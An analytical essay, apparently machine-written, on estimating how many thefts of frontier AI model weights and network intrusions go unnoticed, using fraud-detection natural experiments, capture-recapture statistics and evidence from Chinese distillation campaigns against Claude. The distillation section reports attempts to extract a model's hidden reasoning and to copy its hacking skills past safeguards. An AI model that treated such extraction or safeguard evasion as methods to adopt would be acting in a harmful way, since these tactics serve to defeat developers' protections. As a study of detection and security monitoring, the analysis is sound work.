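An event that makes people look much harder at some targets than at others can also show what normal monitoring misses. Economists used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in this way. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose fraud came to light in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed American firms were Andersen clients, and they all had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old frauds, as did journalists and any investors betting that the firms' shares would fall.

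In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other firms, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The firms could not have foreseen Andersen's collapse when those frauds began, so the collapse can't have deterred them.

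Let v be the share of firms committing fraud, n the chance that normal scrutiny catches a fraud and s the chance that the closer scrutiny does. If v is the same in both groups, the rate of discovered fraud is vn among ordinary firms and vs among former Andersen clients. Dividing one by the other removes v:

vn/(vs) = n/s.

If the closer scrutiny catches every fraud, s is 1 and the ratio equals n, the share of fraud that normal scrutiny catches. If the closer scrutiny misses some, the ratio is higher than n, so the ratio is an upper limit on n.

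| Type of case | Cases found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 0.29 |
| Corrections of misstated accounts | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 63 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement by the SEC over accounts | 59 | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues based their best estimate on the first two rows, because new auditors are well placed to find accounting problems but not, for example, secret price-fixing. They concluded that normal scrutiny catches 33% of fraud, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. On that basis, about 10% of large listed firms commit securities fraud in an average year.

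Some of these numbers are fragile. The ratio for fraud exposed by auditors implies seven cases among former Andersen clients and 14 among the other firms. One more case among the Andersen clients would lower the ratio from 0.29 to 0.26, and one fewer would raise it to 0.34. Leaving out communication and transport companies doubles it to 0.59. Dyck and colleagues describe their results as substantially unchanged when they leave out industries. That is fair for corrected accounts, where the ratio rises only to 0.36, but not for fraud exposed by auditors.

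Andersen's clients may also have been more dishonest to begin with. If they had committed fraud 1.5 times as often as other firms, a ratio of 0.33 would mean that normal scrutiny caught half of all fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no significant excess of discovered fraud among Andersen clients from 1998 to 2000. This is weak evidence, because a lax auditor could have had more fraudulent clients and caught fewer of them. Andersen's clients also scored no higher than other firms on two measures that predict manipulation from a company's published accounts, which is better evidence because the scores don't depend on whether anyone has caught the manipulation.

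The closer scrutiny of former Andersen clients seems to have exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only exposed them sooner, these firms should have had fewer discoveries later on, but from 2004 to 2006 their rates of corrected accounts and SEC enforcement were similar to those of other firms. Over-reporting, which would make the ratio too low, is harder to rule out. The cases of securities fraud are allegations that firms settled out of court, and a nervous new auditor may have insisted on correcting accounts that another would have accepted.

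The Enron scandal also led people to look harder at firms that had never used Andersen, which pushes the ratio up. An earlier draft of the paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that one quarter of fraud was caught and that one large firm in seven was committing fraud. Another study that Dyck and colleagues cite estimated that only 6% of manipulated accounts are detected, though it used a broader definition of misconduct. The estimates therefore vary a good deal, from 6% to about a third, but all of them imply that most fraud goes undetected.

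### Equivalent events in cyber security

The closest equivalent would be the collapse of a security company that several AI developers had hired to monitor their networks. Those developers would have to hire replacements, who would search for anything the first company had missed. Investigators could then compare the number of old intrusions found at these developers with the number found over the same period at developers that used other firms.

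The release of a new hunting tool, such as Google's scanner for the BRICKSTORM backdoor, is a more likely event. But anyone could use that scanner as soon as it came out, so there was no obvious comparison group under normal scrutiny. Researchers could compare companies that happened to have old backups available to scan and companies without such backups, but the result would apply only to BRICKSTORM and closely related backdoors.

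A tip from an intelligence agency is less useful for this purpose because the agency warns the developers that it believes a state has attacked, and those developers probably have more intrusions than the rest. The comparison would be fairer if all five developers received the same list of suspicious servers to search for.

Analysts can also easily compare different periods by mistake. If normal monitoring finds two intrusions a year and a new tool reveals six in its first week, the six may have built up over three years. Normal monitoring would also have found six in that time, so the two methods may be about equally good. Dyck and colleagues avoided this problem by counting discoveries in both groups over the same period.

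### A worked example

Suppose normal monitoring finds 2 intrusions per 100 systems, and a much deeper search of similar systems over the same period finds 8. If the two groups really are similar and all 8 findings are genuine, there were at least 8 intrusions per 100 systems, so normal monitoring caught at most a quarter of them.

The deeper search will have missed some intrusions too. If it finds a share s of all intrusions, the true number per 100 systems is 8/s, and normal monitoring catches a share of 2s/8, or 0.25s. The last column of the table uses this share as the probability that a weight theft is noticed. It assumes that 15 developer-years have passed without a public case, that half of noticed thefts become public, and that outsiders reveal none on their own.

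| Share found by the deeper search (s) | True intrusions per 100 systems | Share caught by normal monitoring | Upper limit on thefts per developer-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 25% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 16 | 12.5% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 32 | 6.25% | 6.4 |

Anyone who assumes the deeper search is perfect would use the first row and could underestimate the limit by a factor of four. Estimating s requires evidence from outside this comparison, such as seeded tests, in which a developer stages harmless imitation thefts and checks whether the search finds them.

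Normal monitoring may also have caught a larger share of intrusions than estimated. If two of the eight findings were false alarms, it caught as many as a third. If the investigators searched systems that already looked suspicious, and these had twice as many intrusions as the others, it caught as many as half.

The number of systems also matters. With 100 systems in each group, the comparison is between 2 findings and 8. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 3% to 125%, so chance alone could explain the difference. With 1,000 in each group and ten times as many findings, the interval narrows to between 15% and 41%.

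A larger sample would not help count intruders that neither search can find. Suppose 100 systems have 8 ordinary intrusions, and normal monitoring finds 2 while the deeper search finds all 8. If state hackers have also broken into another 5 systems without leaving a trace that either search can detect, the results are still 2 and 8. Normal monitoring catches a quarter of the ordinary intruders and none of the state hackers, so the comparison would need a separate detection rate, s, for state operations, based on simulated thefts as hard to detect as a state's.

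## Capture-recapture: estimating the unseen from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of intrusions, including those nobody found, from the overlap between incomplete lists. If two teams search the same systems separately and find mostly the same intrusions, they have probably missed few others. The less their findings overlap, the more they have probably missed.

Biologists use the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch carry a mark. Statisticians who apply it to lists of people or crimes often call it multiple systems estimation. Binette and Steorts (2021) report in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that John Graunt used similar reasoning much earlier, to estimate London's population in 1661.

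### Two lists

Suppose list A contains 20 intrusions, list B contains 15, and 6 are on both. List A therefore has 6 of the 15 intrusions on list B, or 40%. If list B is a fair sample of all intrusions, list A should have about 40% of the total as well, and the total is 20/0.4 = 50. Writing A and B for the lengths of the lists and M for the number of intrusions on both, the estimate is

N = AB/M.

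This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. It tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all when M is zero. Chapman's version corrects most of this:

N = (A + 1)(B + 1)/(M + 1) − 1.

In the example, it gives (21 × 16/7) − 1 = 47. The lists contain 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different intrusions, so an estimated 18 are on neither list.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only six shared intrusions. The usual formula for its variance is

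(A + 1)(B + 1)(A − M)(B − M)/[(M + 1)²(M + 2)],

which here equals 108, for a standard error of about 10. A rough 95% interval runs from 29, the number already seen, to 67. Lists ten times as long with ten times the overlap would give an estimate of about 500, with an interval from roughly 420 to 580. Health researchers have the same difficulty. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* compared three sources of data on HIV patients and suggested that the small overlap between them might explain its wide interval.

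### What happens when the assumptions fail

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study that used Chapman's version, lists the conditions for comparing two sources. Both must use the same definition and contain only real cases. They must cover the same period and place, and the population must be closed, meaning no members join or leave. Whoever compares the lists must recognise every case on both. The sources must also be independent, and every case must be equally likely to be recorded.

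Several of these failures change the overlap, and even a small change can greatly affect the estimate. The table starts from the same lists of 20 and 15.

| Situation | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 6 | 47 |
| Both teams follow the same tips | 12 | 25 |
| The teams divide the work between them | 2 | 111 |
| The analyst fails to recognise two shared intrusions | 4 | 66 |
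| The analyst wrongly treats two pairs of different intrusions as the same | 8 | 36 |
| There are 30 more intrusions that neither team can catch | 6 | 47 |

Shared tips are a likely problem in cybersecurity, because many companies search for the same published signs of an attack. Two teams using the same threat report will find the same intruders and miss the same others. The large overlap makes their lists look nearly complete.

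Matching entries across lists is also difficult. One investigator may record a stolen password in March and another a suspicious server in June, without either knowing that the same intruder was responsible. Missed matches inflate the estimate, and so do false alarms. If 5 of the 15 entries on list B are false alarms that list A does not share, the correct estimate is (21 × 11/7) − 1 = 32, so the false alarms add 15 intrusions to the total.

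Intrusions also begin and end, so their population is rarely closed. Suppose 50 intruders are active in each of two years, but half are replaced after the first. One team catches 40% of the first year's intruders, which is 20, and another catches 30% of the second year's, which is 15. Only 25 intruders were active in both years, so the expected overlap is 25 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 3. The estimate is 83, although only 50 intruders were active at any time and 75 over the two years.

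Unequal catchability is the most serious problem for estimating thefts by states. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each team catches half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones, so each list has 30 entries and the expected overlap is 13, which gives an estimate of 68. The overlap is too large because the teams mostly find the same easy intrusions, even though they work independently.

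The error goes the other way if each team tends to find what the other misses. If one team catches half of the first 50 and a tenth of the rest, and the other team does the reverse, the expected overlap falls to 5 and the estimate rises to 159.

If the two lists are independent, only one of them has to be equally likely to include each intrusion. Even a random audit would not produce such a list, because auditors are less likely to find well-hidden intrusions.

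### Three or more lists

With a third list, investigators can estimate how much pairs of lists depend on each other. Each intrusion then belongs to one of eight groups, according to which lists it is on. Investigators can count the intrusions in seven of these groups, but the eighth contains the intrusions that are on no list.

A log-linear model expresses the logarithm of each group's expected size as a sum of terms. There is one term for the overall level, one for each list and, where needed, one for each pair of lists. A positive pair term means that an intrusion on one list is more likely to be on the other. Seven counts can support seven terms, but a term for dependence among all three lists at once would require the missing eighth count. Statisticians therefore set that term to zero. If x(AB) is the number of intrusions on lists A and B but not C, and so on, the number on no list is

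x(none) = x(A) x(B) x(C) x(ABC)/[x(AB) x(AC) x(BC)].

With more lists, the models allow more kinds of dependence but still set the interaction term for all the lists together to zero. Binette and Steorts stress that no data from the lists can test this assumption.

The published use of capture-recapture closest to network intrusions is a study of ransomware attacks on Dutch businesses between 2019 and 2022, *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025). It combines police reports, the records of one incident-response company, and the leak sites where criminals name victims who have not paid. Matching attacks by the victim's name and size left 477 different attacks, according to a January 2025 draft of the paper, which also gives the full counts.

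| Lists containing the attack | Large firms (over 250 staff) | Medium firms (51–250) | Small firms (up to 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police only | 30 | 48 | 293 |
| Responder only | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Leak sites only | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Police and responder | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Police and leak sites | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Responder and leak sites | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Comparing only two of these lists gives poor estimates. Of the responder's 11 large-firm cases, 10 were also on the police list of 48. From these numbers, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 52 attacks on large firms, fewer than the 57 that the three lists contain. This is probably because large firms that hire a responder also tend to go to the police. Comparing the police list with the leak sites instead gives an estimate of 88.

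The three-list formula does no better when applied to each size of firm separately. For large firms it gives an estimate of zero unseen attacks, because a count in the numerator is zero. For medium firms it gives no finite estimate, because a count in the denominator is zero. For small firms it gives about 33,000 unseen attacks.

Meurs and colleagues therefore fitted a model with fewer terms to all three firm sizes together. It gave 81 unseen attacks on large firms (95% confidence interval 55 to 123) and 131 on medium firms. Adding a term for dependence between the police list and the leak sites roughly doubled these figures, to 169 and 274. Two standard model-selection criteria gave conflicting results on whether to include that term. When the researchers left out the small firms, they got 81 and 130, close to the first estimates, which is some reassurance. They judged their estimate of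 2,373 unseen attacks on small firms unreliable.

The study also compared its results with a government survey, but the two agree less closely than the draft suggests. The study estimated a yearly risk of 1.3% for large firms, while the survey averaged 3.2% over 2021 and 2022. The draft says the survey's figures fall within the study's range of 2.1% to 4.7%, but that range appears to be the number of unseen attacks over all four years divided by the number of large firms, so it isn't comparable with a yearly rate.

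Even a perfect count of ransomware attacks would be only a partial guide to unnoticed weight theft, because ransomware victims know they have been attacked.

### Different totals from the same data

Even unlimited data may not determine a population's size when some members are easier to catch than others, a problem statisticians call "nonidentifiability." Link (2003) proved in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that populations of very different sizes can produce essentially the same observations.

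*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with five rounds of trapping. Each animal has its own chance of capture, and these chances follow either a logit-normal or a beta distribution, both of which statisticians commonly use for probabilities. The table shows how often biologists would catch the animals they catch at least once.

| Distribution of catchability | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times | Animals never caught, per 100 caught |
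|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 38.1% | 23.1% | 16.5% | 12.8% | 9.5% | 83 |
| Beta | 38.1% | 23.1% | 16.6% | 12.7% | 9.5% | 156 |

The two sets of percentages are almost identical, and only an enormous sample could distinguish them. Yet for every 100 animals caught, one distribution implies a population of 183 and the other 256.

The problem can arise even when no animal is nearly impossible to catch. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of capture over six rounds. Two distributions still produce exactly the same observations, so no sample could distinguish them, but one implies 22 uncaught animals per 100 caught and the other implies 15.

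Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, replied that population size is identifiable within commonly used families of distributions. Link had already accepted that this could be true within a single family. But nobody has good grounds for deciding which family correctly describes how spies vary in their chance of being caught.

Binette and Steorts calculated how large this error can be. In one of their examples, two lists together contain 20% of the population, and catchability varies enough that the estimate is only five-ninths of the true total. A third list reduced the error, but a fourth, fifth and sixth made almost no further difference. With fairly modest variation in catchability, estimates from three to six lists were still about half the true number.

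A more modest aim is to estimate the smallest total that fits the data. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that one standard way of fitting these models converges on such a lower bound for the share never caught. The statistician Anne Chao had earlier derived a simple bound that needs only two counts. If k equally effective searches find f₁ intrusions exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, then the number they all missed is at least about

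[(k − 1)/k] × f₁²/(2f₂).

Suppose four searches find 18 intrusions, of which 12 are found by one search, 4 by two and 2 by more than two. The lower bound on the number missed is 0.75 × 12²/(2 × 4) = 13.5, so there were probably at least 31 or 32 in all. The bound works because intrusions found only once are, on average, harder to find than those found twice, and those never found are harder still. It still holds if there are also 30 intrusions that no search could find, but is then far below the total.

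Chao's bound requires the searches to be about equally effective. For the original lists of 20 and 15, it gives 22 unseen intrusions, close to the Lincoln-Petersen figure of 21. If the lists had 28 and 7 entries, still with 6 in common, the bound would again be 22, but Lincoln-Petersen would give fewer than 4. The bound therefore suits repeated searches by similar teams better than a comparison of a developer's long list with an intelligence agency's short one.

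### Cartels

Researchers have applied capture-recapture to several kinds of hidden wrongdoing. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used it to study price-fixing cartels in the European Union. Ormosi tracked the European Commission's detections from year to year, rather than comparing lists from different organisations. Between 1985 and 2005, the Commission uncovered 110 cartel cases involving 492 firms, and it caught 94 of those firms more than once.

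The repeat offenders make the calculation possible. If the Commission caught a firm in 1990 and 1992 but not in 1991, the model treats the firm as still catchable in 1991 and counts that year as a miss. Let φ be the chance that a firm remains catchable from one year to the next, and p the chance that the Commission catches it in a given year. For a firm already caught in year 1, the chance that the Commission misses it in year 2, catches it in year 3 and misses it in year 4 is

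φ₁(1 − p₂) φ₂p₃ [(1 − φ₃) + φ₃(1 − p₄)].

The expression in square brackets covers both explanations for the last miss, since the firm may have dropped out or the Commission may have failed to catch it. The best estimates of φ and p are the values that maximise the likelihood of all the firms' records.

The yearly chance of detection was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. Ormosi regarded these figures as upper limits, because firms that the Commission never caught were presumably harder to catch. Only 29% of firms remained catchable in the year after a capture, compared with 88% in later years. The rest may have stopped colluding or learned to hide it better, and the data can't show which. According to the data description for Ormosi, the version published in 2014 used a longer record of 588 firms caught between 1985 and 2009. It also found that the Commission discovered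 less than a fifth of colluding firms.

In a preliminary paper, *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime*, Bellert, Günster and Kozbur (2026) object that the offenders in such a sample may not represent offenders in general. This is a strong objection if the aim is to estimate a typical detection rate. It matters less for Ormosi's upper limit, which requires only that the uncaught firms were no easier to catch than those that were caught.

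An analyst could use the same approach for state hacking groups, treating each group as a firm. If investigators caught a group in 2023 and 2025, and later evidence showed that it was also active in 2024, 2024 would count as a miss. The result would be an upper limit on the yearly chance of catching an active group. Ormosi's model does not estimate population size, so the analyst could not use it to work out how many groups exist or how many thefts they have committed. One discovery can also expose many offenders at once, as a raid on a cartel does, so there may be far fewer independent captures than groups caught.

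### Phishing sites

In *Fishing for phishes* (2007), Weaver and Collins compared two major reports over 80 days to count phishing sites, the fake web pages that trick people into giving away passwords. One scam can use many web addresses, so they grouped similar sites into scams. They also counted "netblocks", blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses.

The two reports covered about 40% of scams but 80% of the netblocks involved in phishing. The true totals were therefore about 2.5 times the number of scams in the reports, but only 1.25 times the number of netblocks. One likely reason is that a netblock can host several scams, and finding any one of them is enough to include the netblock in a report.

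The choice of unit would have the same effect on a count of intrusions. If a state breaks into a developer's network five times and two lists each record a different break-in, both lists contain the state but they have no intrusion in common. The lists can therefore look nearly complete when counting attackers while missing most of the intrusions. Weaver and Collins also warned that phishing reports may favour certain kinds of site, which would make some scams easier to catch than others.

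### The dispute over modern slavery in Britain

The best-known dispute about the method concerns the number of victims of modern slavery in the United Kingdom. In 2014 the Home Office published an estimate by Bernard Silverman, then its chief scientific adviser, of between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims in 2013. Silverman used five lists: local authorities; police forces and the National Crime Agency; other government bodies; charities; and the public. Together they recorded 2,744 people, of whom only 221, or 8%, appeared on more than one list.

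Binette and Steorts recount the dispute that followed. Whitehead and colleagues argued in 2019 that the method was unreliable for this purpose. Vincent and colleagues, who included researchers behind the main slavery studies, replied that the critics had misunderstood the method. Each side then published another response. They disagreed about the method's assumptions and about whether its results were stable and accurate. Epidemiologists had almost the same argument twenty years earlier.

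Binette and Steorts reanalysed the British data and found that small choices could change the result a great deal. One method adds a term for a pair of lists only if the evidence for dependence passes a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 0.02, the 95% interval was 10,000 to 15,000 victims. A very slightly stricter threshold widened it to between 10,000 and 30,000. They also considered what would happen if the organisations had recorded a few more or a few fewer people. The interval then ran from about 4 to 12 times the number recorded, or roughly 11,000 to 33,000. They concluded that the original narrow interval was probably a fluke.

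Binette and Steorts also tested the methods on groups whose size they knew. For example, local authorities had recorded 94 potential victims, 40 of whom were also on at least one other list. The researchers tried to estimate the 94 from the other lists' records of the 40. They repeated this for 11 groups from three countries. The median estimate was between 14% and 39% too low, depending on the method. The 95% intervals contained the true number 60% to 90% of the time.

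Binette and Steorts found these results highly encouraging, but every person in the test was on at least one organisation's list, so it can't show how well the methods count people whom nobody records. An equivalent test for intrusions would have the same limitation, because it could use only intrusions that somebody had found.

Silverman later cautioned in *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) that the approach is "not a panacea". The paper points out that researchers counting animals can try to design large, independent surveys, whereas researchers studying human rights abuses have to use whatever lists exist. An AI developer is in a better position, because it can arrange for two teams to search the same logs independently.

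### Possible lists for AI developers

Five kinds of organisation might have useful lists of intrusions into frontier developers.

| Source | What its list could contain | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's security team | Intrusions into the developer's own systems | Includes intrusions that outsiders reported to it |
| Cloud provider | Misuse of the accounts and servers that it hosts | Normally alerts the customer |
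| Incident-response firm | Intrusions that it investigated | The developer usually calls it in |
| Intelligence agency | State operations, some seen from the attacker's side | May warn the developer, and omits most ordinary crime |
| Outside researchers | Attackers' servers and malware, or stolen passwords for sale | Often publish or tell the victim |

None of these lists is known to contain a confirmed theft of weights by a state, so there is no overlap between them. The Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by the overlap, so it is undefined here. Chapman's formula gives zero for two empty lists, (1 × 1/1) − 1 = 0, but it would also give zero if there had been fifty unnoticed thefts.

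The LLaMA and Miqu leaks do not help either. Everyone who follows the subject knows about both, so any two lists would include both, and Chapman's formula would give a total of two. The lists overlap completely because the leakers published the files, so the overlap is not evidence about thieves who keep their copies secret.

Capture-recapture is better suited to estimating intrusions into developers' networks than thefts of weights, because intrusions are more common. The organisations supplying the lists would need to agree on what counts as an intrusion, such as unauthorised access to any system that stores, trains or runs a frontier model, and their lists would need to cover the same dates.

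The choice of lists matters more than their number. An incident-response firm's records are nearly useless as a second list if the firm learned of every case from the developer. Suppose the developer knows of 20 intrusions and the firm investigated 5 of them. Chapman's formula gives (21 × 6/6) − 1 = 20, the number of intrusions the developer already knew about. Overlap was similarly high in the Dutch ransomware data, where 10 of the responder's 11 large-firm cases were also on the police list.

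An intelligence agency's list would probably be the most useful one to compare with the developer's. The agency might learn of an intrusion by reading the attackers' messages or watching their servers, and neither method depends on how well the developer monitors its network. The two lists would still not be fully independent, because a spy service that is good at hiding in a network is likely to be good at protecting its messages too. Both lists would then miss the most skilled services, and the estimate would be too low.

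### Who could match the lists

Whoever matches the lists needs to see confidential details. Meurs and colleagues could match records by the victim's name and size because few Dutch firms suffer two ransomware attacks in the same period. There are only about five frontier developers, so the victim's name is not enough to identify an intrusion. Matching would also require the dates, the affected systems, and the servers and malware the attacker used.

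An industry body could compare lists from developers, cloud providers and incident-response firms if their contracts allowed it, but it probably couldn't get an intelligence agency's classified list. A government cyber security agency with cleared staff, such as CISA in the United States, could receive the companies' lists and compare them with classified ones. Companies would probably want a legal guarantee that their entries would not reach regulators or courts. The EU's AI Office should already receive reports of serious breaches from developers that follow the code of practice, but it would need a second list from another source.

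Two organisations can also use cryptographic methods to count the entries they have in common without revealing the others. These methods work well for exact identifiers, such as passport numbers, but two accounts of the same intrusion may not share any exact detail. Each missed match raises the estimate. Human analysts would probably have to make the difficult matches.

Publishing the result carries some risk, because a state that knows how many times it broke in could learn how many of its intrusions the defenders had found. A single total for all developers over several years would reveal less than separate figures for each company.

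### Why tip-offs would bias the result

An agency that discovers an intrusion may warn the developer, who then adds it to its own list. The intrusion is on both lists, although only the agency found it. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in estimates of drug use, where one service may refer a person directly to another. They call such people "precaptured" and show that referrals can seriously bias the standard log-linear models, because referrals often violate the models' assumption that the highest-order term is zero.

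Tip-offs are common in cyber security. In about a third of Mandiant's cases in 2025, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outsider. Agencies are also most likely to issue warnings about serious intrusions, so the bias would be worst for the cases most similar to weight theft.

Suppose that without tip-offs the developer would have found 20 intrusions and the agency 15, with 6 on both lists, giving an estimated total of 47. Now suppose the agency warns the developer about 8 of the 15 it found. The developer would eventually have found 2 of those 8 itself, but the warning came first.

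| How the analyst treats the 8 tip-offs | Developer's list | Agency's list | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as the developer's discoveries | 26 | 15 | 12 | 32 |
| Removes them from the developer's list | 18 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Knows which ones the developer would have found | 20 | 15 | 6 | 47 |

Counting the tip-offs makes the estimate too low, and removing them makes it too high. If the agency warned the developer about everything on its list, counting the tip-offs would give an estimate of 29, as if the two organisations had missed nothing. Correcting for the tip-offs requires knowing what the developer would have found without help, which nobody can observe directly.

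Recording who found each intrusion first, and when, would at least let analysts report both figures as a range. Each organisation could also deposit a dated copy of its list before sharing information. Delaying warnings to keep the lists independent would be hard to justify, since an intruder might copy the weights in the meantime. Agencies sometimes stay silent anyway to protect their sources, as the FBI did about the atomic spy Oscar Seborer. This also keeps the lists more independent, though it lets the intruder carry on undisturbed.

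If analysts could solve the problem of tip-offs, the comparison would also give a direct estimate of how often a developer notices an intrusion. In the example without tip-offs, the developer found 6 of the agency's 15 intrusions, or 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 68%. Suppose developers also notice 40% of weight thefts, half of the thefts they notice become public, and outsiders reveal none on their own. With no public cases in 15 developer-years, the upper limit would be 1 theft per developer-year, or between 0.6 and 2.5 across the confidence interval. The limit would be higher for spies skilled enough to evade the agency too, because developers would probably notice fewer than 40% of their thefts.

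## Signs that someone already holds the weights

A thief's later behaviour may give a theft away even if the developer's own records show nothing. Relevant signs include how rivals use the developer's service, how fast they catch up and what spies overhear. A sign enters an estimate through its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it if a theft has happened divided by the probability of seeing it if none has:

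odds after = odds before × P(sign if theft)/P(sign if no theft).

The odds of a theft are the probability of a theft divided by the probability of no theft, so a 30% probability means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Seeing a sign multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sign if there was a theft divided by its probability if there wasn't. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A sign that is equally likely with or without a theft has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the estimate, however alarming it looks.

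The formula has to be applied to a specific holder and a specific model. Evidence that Alibaba lacks the weights of Anthropic's Claude does little to show whether a Chinese intelligence service has them.

### Distillation campaigns

Chinese companies have put enormous effort into distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says the campaigns have involved billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

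Some of the advisory's details look unreliable. It lists twelve models as distilled by DeepSeek between late 2024 and mid-2025, but three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The distillation campaigns themselves are much less doubtful, because the American companies can see the queries arriving.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, accuses seven Chinese companies, five of which are also in the advisory. It gives these figures for exchanges with Claude:

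| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Approximate daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

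In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had counted 16 million exchanges by three companies.

A company that already held Claude's weights would seem to have no need to question the model through fake accounts. It could do so on its own computers, without Anthropic watching, and learn more from each answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the original form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, which developers' services don't expose.

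Some of the companies' behaviour is hard to explain if they had the weights. Anthropic's service hides Claude's raw reasoning, and one company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract it. Anyone running the weights could read the reasoning directly. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top publicly available model, but gave up because of its safeguards and switched to models with weaker ones. With Fable's weights, Zhipu could have trained the safeguards away. This is good evidence that the people running Zhipu's campaign did not have Fable's weights at the time.

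One reply to this argument is that an intelligence service that stole the weights might not share them with companies, because every additional holder makes exposure more likely. Another is that government awareness of the campaigns doesn't show that the government was helping.

A stolen model also goes out of date. Alibaba's campaign targeted two successive versions, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and a company that had stolen the first would still want answers from the second. The campaigns are therefore evidence only about the models the companies queried, and only up to the time of the queries.

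Outputs are also easier to use than stolen weights. A company can train a model of any architecture on transcripts, but it needs spare chips to run a stolen model. Interconnects argues that Chinese companies have more money than chips, so querying someone else's model is a way to buy computing power. If each exchange uses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Interconnects assumed for the earlier campaigns, Alibaba collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. At RAND's 2024 estimate of at most half a cent per thousand tokens, generating them from stolen weights would cost no more than $8 million to $19 million. Alibaba could easily afford that, so the argument depends on a shortage of chips.

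Some companies passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi. A company without Claude's weights might do this, but so might a company that has the weights and too few chips to serve them.

The replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an estimator gives a 30% probability that a particular company holds the weights, and thinks the company would run such a campaign with 60% probability if it had them and 90% if it did not. Seeing the campaign then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, which lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.29 and the probability from 30% to 22%. If the company also struggled to extract hidden reasoning, the 60% might be better set at 30%, which would lower the probability to 12.5%.

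If a state agency steals the weights and shares them with no one, the ratio is close to 1, because the companies don't know about the theft and run the same campaigns either way. A 30% probability of theft therefore stays at 30%. If there is a 20% chance that the agency would share the weights with the company, the probability of a campaign given a theft is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84. The ratio is then 0.93, and the estimate falls only to 29%.

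The campaigns by the six companies in the advisory are not independent evidence, so their ratios should not all be multiplied together. If one company found stolen weights a poor substitute for fresh outputs, the others probably would too, and six campaigns with the same explanation are little more evidence than one. Applying 0.67 six times would wrongly cut a 30% probability that an agency stole the weights and shared them with everyone to below 4%.

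State hackers' use of Claude is better evidence about whether states hold its weights. Anthropic describes Russian spies, whom it links to the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, using Claude to run phishing campaigns and rebuild malware that security software had detected. Anthropic could watch them and cut off their access. A spy agency that had Claude's weights could have done this work in private, so the case is some evidence that this group did not have them. But spy agencies keep secrets from their own staff, and the people who run phishing campaigns might be the last to get access to a stolen model.

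### The gap between closed and open-weight models

If companies were building on stolen weights, their models might catch up suspiciously fast. Several organisations measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index of general capability, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag of individual models in days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both give figures for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 public and private benchmarks.

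| What was measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Task length, September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
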